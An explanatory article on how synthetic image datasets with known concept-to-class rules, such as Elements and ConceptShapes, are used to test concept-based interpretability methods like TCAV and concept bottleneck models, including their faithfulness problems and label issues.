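# Synthetic image datasets with known concept-to-class rules for testing interpretability methods

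## Concept-based explanations and why they need an answer key

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which depend on a very large set of internal numbers. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts these numbers until the network labels example pictures correctly. The finished network can be highly accurate even though its numbers mean nothing to a person who reads them. Concept-based explanation methods are meant to describe what such a network relies on in familiar terms, such as stripes, a colour or a curved beak.

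These methods can give wrong answers, and the errors are hard to detect on photographs because nobody knows what the network relies on. Researchers have therefore built synthetic image datasets, in which a computer draws or renders every picture and a rule written beforehand specifies how concepts determine the class. They intend the rule as an answer key for explanations. Whether it can serve as one depends on the trained network as well as on the pictures, and the dependence on the network causes most of the difficulty.

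### A classifier for striped triangles

Suppose each picture shows one shape on a plain background. The shape is a triangle, a square or a circle, its surface is solid, spotted or striped, and it has one of several colours. The labelling rule puts a picture in the class "striped triangle" if the shape is a triangle and has stripes. Colour is a distractor because it appears in every picture but does not affect the label.

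A picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, one set for each pixel, and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up, and usually applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative results with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given picture are that layer's activations. If there are m of them, the picture corresponds to a point in an m-dimensional space. The last layer produces one number per class, and the higher the number for "striped triangle", the more strongly the output favours that label.

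In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field, Schwalbe (2022) defines a concept as any notion that natural language can describe and that a person could attach as a label to an image or a patch of it. Examples include whole scenes, objects, body parts, materials, textures and colours. In the running example, striped, triangle and red are all concepts. "Striped triangle" also fits the definition, but it is already the class, and researchers are mainly interested in concepts that the network never has to output.

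### What there is to test

A saliency map is a heat map that marks each pixel by how strongly it affects the output. More generally, a method can give an importance score to each region of an image, or to each named part, such as a bird's beak or tail. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) note in *Explaining Explainability* that even a faithful saliency map shows where in the image the network's response comes from, but not what the network responds to. A map for the striped triangle would highlight the triangle, and would look much the same whether the network responded to the stripes, the corners or the colour.

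Concept methods try to identify what a model responds to. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) sorts them by whether the concepts take part in the prediction or an analyst brings them in after training, and by whether people specify the concepts or an algorithm finds them. With concept vectors, an analyst supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, after training and gets a direction in the activations and a score for how much that direction matters to a class. Concept discovery doesn't need those examples. In ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations), as Schwalbe describes it, an algorithm takes small patches of images, clusters their activations, and treats each cluster as a concept. A person still has to decide what, if anything, the patches in a cluster have in common.

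A concept bottleneck model (CBM) builds the concepts into the classifier. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) calls the model's two modules a concept extractor and an inference layer. The extractor turns the image into one number per concept, and the inference layer, which is simple enough to inspect, computes the class from those numbers. If the values for "striped" and "triangle" are high and the value for "red" is low, a reader can work out which of them affected the result, but can't tell from this whether the number labelled "striped" responds to stripes.

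### From example images to a TCAV score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV), on which much later work builds. The analyst starts with a probe dataset, which has one set of images with the concept and a second set without it. Random images usually suffice for the second set. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. For one test, Kim and colleagues used a search engine to collect just 30 pictures per concept.

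The analyst feeds both sets through the trained network, leaves its weights alone, and records the activations **a** at one chosen layer. A linear classifier then looks for a vector **v** and a number b such that

**v** · **a** + b > 0 for images with stripes, and **v** · **a** + b ≤ 0 for the others.

The vector **v** is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the two groups and points to the striped side. It is the CAV for stripes at that layer. The classifier seldom separates the groups perfectly; Nicolson and colleagues put the usual accuracy at 80–95%.

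Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (4, 5) over the striped probe images and (1, 1) over the others. One accepted method subtracts the second average from the first, giving (3, 4). Dividing by this vector's length, 5, gives the CAV **v** = (0.6, 0.8).

So far the analyst has a direction that goes with stripes, and no evidence that the class output depends on it. To get some, take a picture x of a striped triangle, with activations **a**, and move **a** a tiny distance ε along **v**. Write h for the part of the network that turns these activations into the output for "striped triangle". The sensitivity of that output to stripes is the directional derivative

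S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(**a** + ε**v**) − h(**a**)] / ε = ∇h(**a**) · **v**.

The gradient ∇h(**a**) lists how fast the output changes with each activation. If it is (2, −1) for this picture, then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a step of length 0.01 towards stripes raises the output by about 0.004. For another picture the gradient may be (1, −1), which gives S = −0.2, so the same step lowers the output. The gradient can differ between pictures because the later layers are non-linear. If no non-linear step follows the chosen layer, every picture has the same gradient and therefore the same S. The procedure then degenerates, so Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out.

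The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images with a positive derivative:

TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images).

If eight of ten pictures of striped triangles have a positive derivative, the score is 8/10 = 0.8. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) give the usual interpretation in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*. A score near 1 means the concept pushes the model towards the class, a score near 0 means it pushes the model away, and a score around 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

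The score of 0.8 depends only on the signs of the derivatives, so eight derivatives of 0.001 give the same score as eight derivatives of 10. It therefore does not mean that stripes account for four fifths of the decision. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) also observes that a concept with no influence can get the same score of 0 as one with a negative influence, because a derivative of exactly zero counts as "not positive".

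Another problem is that any two sets of images yield a CAV, even two sets of random images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and apply a t-test, which checks whether an average differs from a given value by more than chance would produce. They keep the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. Nicolson and colleagues compare against random vectors directly. They train 30 CAVs with the same striped images and a different random set each time, train further CAVs with random images on both sides, and accept the concept if a two-group t-test finds different mean scores at p < 0.01. The mean score of the random vectors, which they call the null, is often close to 0.5. When it isn't, the comparison matters, because if random directions also averaged 0.8 for striped triangles, a score of 0.8 for stripes would be meaningless.

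Repetition also partly addresses another weakness, which is that the score depends on the choice of random images. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, for the same network and concept, merely because the random images changed. They prove that the CAV converges as the number N of random images grows, with a variance that falls roughly as 1/N. The score need not converge, because where the true sensitivity is zero, even a tiny change in the vector can flip the sign. Schnoor and colleagues propose replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth one, in which a derivative near zero contributes about one half. The scores are still least stable for borderline concepts, which are the ones an analyst would most want to know about.

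### Convincing explanations and true ones

If the stripes score passes its test, people will readily believe it, because stripes are what they would look for themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this property plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to humans. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They were writing about language systems, but the distinction applies to other models too. They argue against letting people judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

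An experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that people can be confident in wrong conclusions drawn from saliency maps. They trained networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was right. Then they tested the networks on pictures without captions. Accuracy stayed high for cabs, so the networks had relied more on the picture than on the caption, even where the caption had always been correct in training. Next they showed saliency maps for these networks to 50 online workers and asked how important the picture and the caption had been to the networks. The workers answered correctly 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were very confident about as often when wrong as when right. The maps may not be entirely at fault, since a map can be correct at every pixel and still mislead the person looking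 at it. But asking the workers only whether the maps were convincing would not have shown what the networks relied on.

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) also need to be tested for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is a claim to verify like any other, and *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that bottlenecks added to trained networks can reach high accuracy without being faithful.

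Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers test faithfulness with proxies. These rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out. A labelling rule is one such proxy. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, comparing an explanation with reasons that people supplied tests plausibility, while comparing it with reasons that follow uniquely from how the makers generated the data can test fidelity, which is roughly the same as faithfulness. The central assumption of both tests is that a model that predicts accurately follows the intended reasons, according to the online catalogue that DFKI, a German AI research centre, keeps alongside the review.

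That assumption can fail. *AttributionLab* (2023) objects that a known link between features and labels does not guarantee that the network will use those features. We therefore need to distinguish the data ground truth, which is how the labelling rule relates concepts to classes, from the model ground truth, which is how those concepts influence the outputs of a particular trained network. In the running example, the data ground truth is that stripes and triangularity determine the class, but colour does not.

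In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) drew simple shapes in three classes. Colour, shape, scale and orientation varied strictly together in the training pictures, so any one of the four was enough to get every label right. They then tested the trained networks on pictures where these cues conflicted, for example with the colour of one class and the shape of another. All three types of network relied on colour, with an accuracy near 100% when colour determined the correct answer. For two of the types, accuracy was 33.3% when shape, scale or orientation determined the answer, which is chance with three classes. The third type also used the other cues slightly.

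Here, under the data ground truth, four cues predict the class equally well, but the model ground truth for two of the three network types is colour alone. An evaluator who marked explanations against the data would reject the faithful explanation ("colour") for leaving out three cues, and would accept an explanation that listed all four. The evaluator could not detect this problem from high accuracy on pictures like the training ones, because a network can reach that accuracy using any one of the four cues.

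### Three questions for a test dataset

Nicolson and colleagues built a dataset called Elements from computer-drawn shapes with varying colours and textures to help determine whether a network represents a concept, whether it uses that concept for its prediction, and how it represents correlated concepts.

We learn little about whether a network uses a concept from whether it represents that concept, or the reverse. In Schnoor and colleagues' account, the accuracy of the linear classifier behind a CAV helps show whether the network encodes the concept, while the derivatives help show whether the prediction depends on it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, show why one measurement cannot replace the other. They trained each network to classify objects by one property (shape, texture or colour), then fitted linear classifiers to the activations to test which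 of the three could be decoded. Training made the two irrelevant properties harder to decode, but accuracy for both stayed above chance. Colour could be decoded perfectly even from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network. An accurate CAV for red in the striped-triangle network is therefore expected and is not evidence that red matters to the class.

A model may also represent a property weakly even when that property predicts the label. When Hermann and Lampinen made two properties equally predictive of the label, one was always much easier to decode from the trained model than the other. When the two properties were colour and shape, colour was easier to decode, and shape was harder to decode from some layers than it had been before training.

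Correlation between concepts can also affect what a vector means. Suppose that only triangles are red in the training images. An analyst collects red images, fits a CAV and labels it "red", but the direction may respond to triangles too. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. A high TCAV score for red then has at least two possible explanations. The network may use colour, contrary to the labelling rule, or it may use shape correctly while the vector encodes some shape along with colour. The analyst can't tell which from the score alone. To find out more, the makers of a synthetic dataset can produce a second training set in which every shape comes in every colour, train another network on it, and see whether the high score for red goes away.

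## What ImageNet and other photograph collections cannot settle

Researchers can break the link between red and triangles in a drawn dataset by adding some red squares, but with photographs they mostly have to accept whatever links the pictures contain. Many still test concept methods on photographs, some using ImageNet, a large collection in which each picture has a label for its main object, and others using collections in which annotators have also marked concepts. Such tests often show that two explanations of a network disagree, or that a concept vector behaves oddly. They seldom show which explanation is right, or whether the fault lies with the method, the images or the network.

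### One network, two probe datasets

A CAV depends on the probe images as well as on the network. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests how much by explaining the same network twice. The network sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One explanation used photographs from ADE20k (19,733 images) and the other used Pascal (10,103 images). Both collections have labels for objects and their parts. The network and the methods stayed the same, so any difference between the explanations had to come from the probe images or from chance in the fitting.

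The simplest method tested fits a weighted sum of concept labels to the network's predictions. For the class "hockey arena", the largest weights went to grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with labels from ADE20k, and to plaything and road with labels from Pascal. Another method, NetDissect, names single neurons after the concepts that activate them strongly. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two datasets. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The neurons usually scored below NetDissect's threshold for a strong response to the other dataset's concept, which suggests that the names don't differ merely because a neuron can respond to several things.

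The team also fitted two CAVs for each of 32 concepts and compared each pair by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The average similarity was about 0.08. Yet given one image with the concept and one without, the vectors still ranked the one with the concept higher about 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal.

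Nearly perpendicular vectors can produce different TCAV scores. The stripes vector in the earlier example was **v** = (0.6, 0.8). If a second probe dataset gives **w** = (0.8, −0.6), the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. For the picture with gradient (1, −1), the sensitivity is −0.2 along **v** and 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 along **w**. This picture of a striped triangle therefore counts towards the score for stripes under the second probe dataset but not under the first.

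ADE20k's explanation is more plausible, because an ice rink belongs in a hockey arena and a plaything does not, but the network may have learned something odd. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the collections do. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They advise choosing probe images that resemble the training images, which is sensible but hard to do because few large collections have concept labels. It also has a drawback, since a probe dataset that resembles the training data will tend to contain the same correlations between concepts.

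### Concepts that appear together

A linear classifier only has to separate the two sets of images it receives, so it can use anything that tends to appear with the concept. Pictures of horses, for example, often also show grass, fences and riders. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) measured how well a classifier can separate the sets using only these accompanying features.

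Using a network trained on ImageNet, they fitted an ordinary CAV for each of 148 kinds of object, with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. They then ran this classifier on more images labelled as not containing the object until they had 50 false positives. Next they fitted a second CAV, using the false positives in place of the images with the object, so the second CAV for "horse" was fitted without any pictures labelled as containing a horse. On new test images, half of which contained the object, the ordinary classifiers averaged 81% accuracy and the second set 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

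The two vectors for a concept also had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet". This similarity deserves less weight than the accuracies, because the first classifier was used to choose the second's training images, which would make their vectors somewhat similar anyway. A classifier trained without any horse pictures can reach 74% accuracy, so an accuracy of 81% is poor evidence that a vector labelled "horse" represents horses. The experiment does not prove that ordinary CAVs ignore horses, however, since horses may well account for the seven-point difference.

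*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) proposes a fix that adjusts CAVs after fitting to make the vectors for different concepts closer to perpendicular. The paper tests this on photographs of faces and on synthetic images of birds. With the faces, it is hard to know when to stop adjusting, because if a network treats two facial features as one, perpendicular vectors will misdescribe it.

Correlation causes similar trouble in concept bottleneck models, even though they learn concepts from labels during training. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, trained the concept-predicting part of such a model on CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. When they edited the bill out of a photograph, the model still predicted several properties of the bill with high confidence, and it did so for two of them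 even after they removed the whole head.

One edited bird cannot show a pattern, so Heidemann and colleagues also tested pairs of concepts. For each pair, they compared the model's accuracy on test images that have both concepts or neither with its accuracy on images that have exactly one. A model that recognises each concept by itself should do about equally well on both groups. On CUB-200, the gap was widest for pairs with a correlation close to 1 or −1. But strongly correlated concepts seldom appear apart, and in a collection of German traffic signs they could make the comparison for only 18 of 903 pairs.

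Even where the comparison was possible, the result was not always clear. Some signs show the digit 1 and others the digit 2, and the two concepts have a correlation of 0.64. The comparison suggested that the model had learned "2" less well than "1". Erasing the digits suggested otherwise, because removing the 1 barely changed the predictions for either concept, while removing the 2 changed both. The authors suspect that other correlated features were involved.

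The result was clearer with rendered 3D shapes, where the researchers could set the correlation between a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat facets). With a correlation of 0.89 and half of the usual training data, the model was bad at recognising icospheres, but this showed only on a test set without the correlation. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy on uncorrelated pictures was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. Such a test needs many pictures that contain one shape and not the other. A program can render these, but photographs can't provide them for features that always occur together in nature, such as a bird species and the shape of its bill.

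### Faulty concept labels

So far we have treated the labels as correct. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt this in *Measuring What Matters*. They surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020 and examined the ten datasets these papers used most. CUB-200 appears in 72 of the papers, more than three times as many as the next most used dataset, a collection of animal photographs.

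CUB-200 has every flaw on their list. Annotators made mistakes or were unsure, some values are missing (for instance, because the relevant part of the bird was not visible), some of the 312 attributes are a matter of opinion, and correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose. Each of the ten datasets has at least one of these flaws. Eight of them, including collections of skin lesion images with medical labels, contain subjective concepts.

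If a model's concept prediction disagrees with such a label, either could be wrong. This complicates another finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues, that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they explain. They scored how well a classifier ranks pictures with a given concept or class above the rest, adjusting for how common it is. On CUB-200, the median score was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. In the scene data, the five most important concepts for "bathroom" (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door) were all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. They argue that a network is unlikely to identify bathrooms by their bathtubs if it is worse at recognising bathtubs than bathrooms.

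The argument is good if the labels are accurate. If annotators mislabelled many of the bills, however, even a network that recognised every bill would get a low score. The comparison also favours the classes, because training adjusted a whole network to recognise them but only a linear classifier on fixed activations to recognise the concepts. With generated images, such as the robots and Sudoku boards in Skirzyński and colleagues' own benchmarks, the program that draws a picture also records its concepts, so the labels contain errors only if the makers put them there.

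### Measures that stand in for an answer key

Without a labelling rule, researchers can still check whether an explanation contains enough information to reproduce the network's output. Several faithfulness measures do this, and Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested whether these measures can tell a good explanation from a random one.

They needed an explanation that was certain to be right, so they took it from the network's last layer. That layer computes the output for a class as **h** · **f** plus a constant, where **h** holds the activations and **f** the learned weights for the class. The weights **f** can be written as α**v**, where α is the length of **f** and **v** is a vector of length 1. If **v** is called the concept and α its importance, then α(**h** · **v**) equals **h** · **f** exactly. For example, if **h** = (2,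 1) and **f** = (3, 4), then **h** · **f** = 6 + 4 = 10. The length of **f** is 5 and **v** is (0.6, 0.8), so **h** · **v** = 2 and α(**h** · **v**) = 5 × 2 = 10.

Kumar and Ahuja then corrupted this explanation in two steps. First they replaced the importances with random numbers but kept the concepts, and then they made the concepts random too. A sound measure should give worse scores at each step. They tested two measures from earlier work, ICE and ConceptSHAP, and one of their own, SURF, on a network that classifies photographs of objects. The first three rows of the table give the share of images for which the class reproduced from the explanation matched the network's prediction.

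| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, same class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP, same class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF, same class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, error in probabilities | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

ICE's measure did not detect the random importances because it doesn't use them. It rebuilds the activations from the concepts and feeds them to the original last layer. ConceptSHAP's measure doesn't use the importances either, and it trains an additional small network, with about a million parameters, to rebuild the activations. Its score therefore depends on how that training went as well as on the explanation, and it gave random concepts far higher scores than perfect ones.

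SURF multiplies each concept's value by its importance and adds up the results. It measures the error over all classes as half the sum of the differences between the network's probabilities and the reproduced ones, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Matching the top class is not enough, because even random importances do so 97.5% of the time.

SURF was bound to do well on the perfect explanation because its formula has the same form as the layer that supplied the explanation. For the same reason, it works only at the last layer. Its scores also don't measure whether concepts are labeled correctly. A vector labeled "stripes" may reproduce the output perfectly even if it has nothing to do with stripes.

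### Concept vectors for a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues ran into several of these difficulties at once when they tried CAVs on skin cancer, following an earlier study that used them for diagnosis. They trained a network to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. Given one melanoma and one other lesion, it rated the melanoma as more suspicious 91% of the time.

They used a probe dataset of photographs with expert labels for 12 clinical concepts. An expert might describe a lesion's vascular structures as regular, irregular or absent. The researchers themselves labelled three more concepts that have no medical meaning but a network might exploit: dark corners, dark borders and the presence of a ruler. They fitted 30 CAVs per concept, with 70 images of the concept.

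When the negative examples were random images, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate, where 50% is chance. The researchers therefore switched to images in which the experts had labelled the concept "absent", which raised accuracy to 60–75%. Classifiers for the three non-medical concepts reached 80–90%, perhaps because those concepts are visually simpler.

Judging the TCAV scores by plausibility alone would have missed a problem with some of the concept vectors. Irregular structures scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and for many of the clinical concepts the scores were similar across the network's layers. But the scores looked much the same with the random negatives, even though some of the vectors trained with those negatives came from classifiers that were barely more accurate than guessing.

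Nicolson and colleagues then compared the vectors with one another. "Regular" and "irregular" exclude each other, so their vectors should point in different directions. With the "absent" negatives, however, the vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of zero or less with every concept except irregular vascular structures, where it was 0.11. Other opposites were also often each other's closest match. The pattern disappeared with random negatives, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negative set caused it.

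A small calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose the activations average (1, 1) for lesions without vascular structures, (4, 2) for regular ones and (2, 4) for irregular ones. Subtracting the "absent" average gives (3, 1) for "regular" and (1, 3) for "irregular", and these vectors have a cosine similarity of 6/10 = 0.6. Both largely encode that vascular structures are present. Subtracting the "regular" and "irregular" averages from each other instead gives (2, −2) and (−2, 2), which are exact opposites.

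The researchers trusted neither set of clinical vectors, the first because of its low accuracy and the second because the vectors did not seem to represent the concepts they were labelled with. The second judgment is somewhat doubtful, because a similarity of 0.11 is small and the network may itself store both kinds of structure in similar directions. If so, the vectors would describe the network fairly well and only their labels would be misleading. Testing this would require pairs of lesions that differ only in regularity, which a collection of patients' photographs is unlikely to contain.

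### What photographs reveal that drawings may not

Still, doctors would apply these methods to photographs of skin, and a method that works on striped triangles may fail there. Skirzyński and colleagues concede that their own generated benchmarks simplify real tasks and may overestimate performance, so the benchmarks should complement validation on real data, not replace it.

Photographs also expose researchers to problems they would not have thought to include in synthetic images. In the melanoma network, for example, layer activations form a grid that roughly follows the picture, so Nicolson and colleagues could measure how strongly each part of the grid contributes to a CAV. The CAV for dark borders relied mainly on the top of the picture. They suspected a bias in the probe images and randomly flipped them horizontally and vertically. The classifier's accuracy improved, but the vector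 stayed lopsided, which suggests that the network itself encodes dark borders unevenly. On ImageNet, they also found that the TCAV scores for stripes changed from layer to layer.

A remedy can also look more effective on a simple dataset than it would be on real photographs. Heidemann and colleagues gave extra weight in training to pictures with only one of two correlated shapes. At a correlation of 0.94, this raised accuracy for the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. However, their rendered pictures had only one correlated pair, and they point out that real collections usually have several.

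Some researchers edit or generate photographs so that only one concept changes, which gives them part of the control that drawings allow. The usefulness of a finding from drawings depends on whether it carries over to real images. Skirzyński and colleagues expect it to carry over when the real task shares the mechanism that produced the finding, and only real images can provide evidence that it does. Experiments with rendered shapes showed that a model can pass an ordinary test while failing to recognise one of two correlated concepts. The example of the bird without a bill gives reason to suspect that the same happens with photographs.

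## How a written rule becomes labelled images

A program that draws images, called a generator, can draw correlated concepts separately as often as its makers want. They must make several choices before it draws anything, and some of those choices limit what anyone can learn from the images.

Elements, the dataset of coloured shapes by Nicolson and colleagues, is a convenient example because its rule is short. Nicolson's public code, *Elements*, defines the colours, shapes and textures in three separate files, so other researchers can add their own. Of the four other main components, one describes a single object, another places several objects on a canvas, a third controls which combinations of concepts may occur, and the last selects example images of a concept.

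### Choosing the concepts and how often they meet

The makers first decide which properties count as concepts. The standard version of Elements has six colours (red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta), five shapes (square, circle, triangle, plus and cross) and three textures (solid, spotted and diagonally striped). Each object has one colour, one shape and one texture, so there are 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 kinds of object.

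Datasets differ in which properties they treat as concepts. In the rendered 3D scenes that Heidemann and colleagues used to study correlation, the only concepts are six shapes, such as cube, cone and torus. Colour varies at random among eight values, and size and material also vary at random. Red is therefore not a concept in these scenes, although it is one in Elements.

The makers next set the joint probabilities, which specify how often each combination of concepts occurs. The overall shares of red objects and triangles don't determine how many objects are both. Suppose 1/6 of all objects are red and 1/5 are triangles. If the program picks colour and shape independently, 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/30 of the objects are red triangles. If the makers instead require every red object to be a triangle, 1/6 of the objects are red triangles and another 1/30 are triangles of other colours, which still gives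 1/5 triangles in total. Nicolson and colleagues normally make all combinations equally likely, and link red to triangles only in altered versions.

### Counting the classes

Elements defines a class for every combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles". The concepts must come from different groups, since no object has two colours. A picture belongs to a class if at least one object in it has all the concepts in the class's name. A simpler version with fewer colours and shapes makes it possible to check the method.

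| | Standard | Simple |
|---|---|---|
| Colours, shapes, textures | 6, 5, 3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Colour and shape | 6 × 5 = 30 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Colour and texture | 6 × 3 = 18 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Shape and texture | 5 × 3 = 15 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| All three | 6 × 5 × 3 = 90 | 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 |
| Total classes | 153 | 69 |

Nicolson and colleagues report 69 classes for the simple version, which matches the count. This also confirms that combinations without a shape, such as "striped red", are classes, because the total would otherwise be 60.

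Each picture has four objects and belongs to at least 4 classes (if all the objects are of the same kind) and at most 16. A striped red triangle alone puts it in "red triangles", "striped triangles", "striped red" and "striped red triangles". The network therefore outputs a separate yes or no for each of the 153 classes.

### Why there are four objects in a picture

If each picture had only one object, a network could find striped triangles by checking for stripes and a triangle anywhere in the picture, without checking that the triangle is the striped object. With several objects, this shortcut fails when a picture contains a striped circle and a solid triangle but no striped triangle.

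We can work out how often that happens. Suppose the program draws the four objects independently, with all 90 kinds equally likely. A picture has no stripes with probability (2/3)⁴ = 0.1975 and no triangle with probability (4/5)⁴ = 0.4096. It has neither with probability (2/3 × 4/5)⁴ = 0.0809. The probability that it has both is therefore

1 − 0.1975 − 0.4096 + 0.0809 = 0.4738.

Each object has a 1 in 15 chance of being a striped triangle, so a picture with four objects contains at least one with probability 1 − (14/15)⁴ = 0.2412. A network that used the shortcut would wrongly answer yes for about 23% of all pictures. Its accuracy would be about 77%, barely better than the 76% from always answering no.

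Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network has to represent concepts by object and location rather than for the picture as a whole. This seems true of any network that classifies nearly every picture correctly. But the network need not have separate detectors for stripes and triangles, since a single detector for striped corners might be enough.

### Drawing the picture

The program now draws the objects on a 256 × 256 pixel canvas. It varies four properties that the standard labelling rule doesn't use: each object's position, size (48 to 80 pixels), brightness (pixel values from 153 to the maximum of 255) and what Nicolson and colleagues call texture shift. Texture shift moves the pattern slightly relative to the object's edge. Without it, every spotted triangle might have a spot at the same distance from its tip, and a network could learn that detail instead of what spots look like.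 Varying brightness likewise stops the network from recognising red by one exact pixel value.

### Recording what is in the picture

The program saves the concepts as it draws, so its labels have no accidental errors, unlike those of the bird dataset CUB-200. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (Opsahl and Antun, 2024) describes how an attempt to clean up the bird labels introduced new mistakes. Researchers took a majority vote within each species and gave all its pictures the same concept labels, so a bird whose tail is out of sight may still have a label for its tail. The concept-based models that Opsahl and Antun trained on this version got 15 or more of the 112 concepts wrong on about half the pictures. When they trained similar models on their own drawn images, the models learned the concepts well, but these concepts were also far fewer and simpler,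 so clean labels may explain only part of the difference.

Skirzyński and colleagues let users of their benchmarks, among them the robot generator, lower the quality of the annotations on purpose.

The makers must also choose an annotation format. Schwalbe lists several, including yes-or-no labels for a whole image, masks that mark a concept's pixels, numerical values and bounding boxes. For Elements, yes-or-no labels for a whole picture would lose information needed to apply the rule. One picture might show a striped triangle and a solid circle, and an otherwise identical picture a solid triangle and a striped circle. Both contain stripes, a solid surface, a triangle and a circle, so their labels would be the same, though only the first belongs to "striped triangles". Recomputing the classes from the annotations therefore requires a separate entry for each object. The problem doesn't arise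 in a 15-shape dataset for testing concept discovery, where each object stands for just one concept.

### Drawing probe images to order

The same generator can supply the probe dataset for a concept vector. For "red", Nicolson and colleagues use pictures in which all four objects are red but have random shapes and textures as positive examples, and random pictures from the dataset as negative examples. Both sets therefore resemble the training images in size, brightness and background.

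Many of the negative examples also contain the concept, however. If a third of all objects are striped, 1 − (2/3)⁴ = 80% of random pictures contain at least one striped object, and all four objects are striped in one picture out of 81. The linear classifier thus learns to separate pictures full of stripes from pictures with fewer stripes. The resulting vector should still point towards stripes, but it may measure how much of the picture they cover more than whether there are any.

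Researchers can also make probe images by prompting a text-to-image model for pictures of stripes, for example, but someone must then check that the pictures show the concept as real ones do. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi (2026) compared concept representations from generated and real images and tested how removing the concept from the class images changed explanations. Based on the results, Astolfi warned of unsolved problems with using generated images to analyse models. In Elements, a striped object is striped by construction, so only the network and the interpretability method remain in doubt.

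### Choosing the class before the concepts

In Elements, the program picks concepts and works out the classes from them. ConceptShapes, a family of datasets by Opsahl and Antun, reverses this order. Its program starts with a class, which is a pair of shapes such as "triangle-rectangle" or "triangle-triangle". The datasets use four, five or six shapes, which give 10, 15 or 21 classes, counting pairs of the same shape.

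The program then samples the concepts. Five of them describe the shapes, which can be big or small, blue or yellow, and striped or plain, with outlines that are thick or thin and red or white. A larger version has four more concepts, for the colour and stripes of the upper and lower halves of the background. Each concept applies to the whole picture, so either both shapes get thick outlines or neither does. Position and rotation are random.

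For each class, the makers decide in advance which concepts are likely. A likely concept appears with probability s, which can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and the others appear with probability 1 − s. Suppose stripes are likely for "triangle-circle" and unlikely for "square-square", and the program draws 1,000 pictures of each. On average we would get these numbers:

| s | Striped "triangle-circle" pictures | Striped "square-square" pictures | "Triangle-circle" pictures that fit the class's pattern in all five concepts |
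|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 31 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 200 | 328 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

The last column is 1,000 × s⁵ because each of the five concepts takes its more likely value with probability s. At s = 0.5, stripes don't help tell the two classes apart. At s = 0.8, a person who knew only that a picture had stripes and guessed "triangle-circle" would be right 80% of the time, and at s = 1 they would always be right. Opsahl and Antun used s = 0.98 in their main experiments, where about 90% of pictures fit the pattern in all five concepts. They wanted the concepts to be useful without determining the class or being determined by it.

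The shapes always identify the class, whatever the value of s. At s = 1 the other concepts can also identify it if no two classes have the same pattern, so a network could ignore the shapes. Opsahl and Antun's results suggest that networks do use the other concepts. As s rose, all their models became more accurate, including an ordinary network trained without concept labels. But a higher s also makes images of the same class more alike, which may have made the shapes themselves easier to learn.

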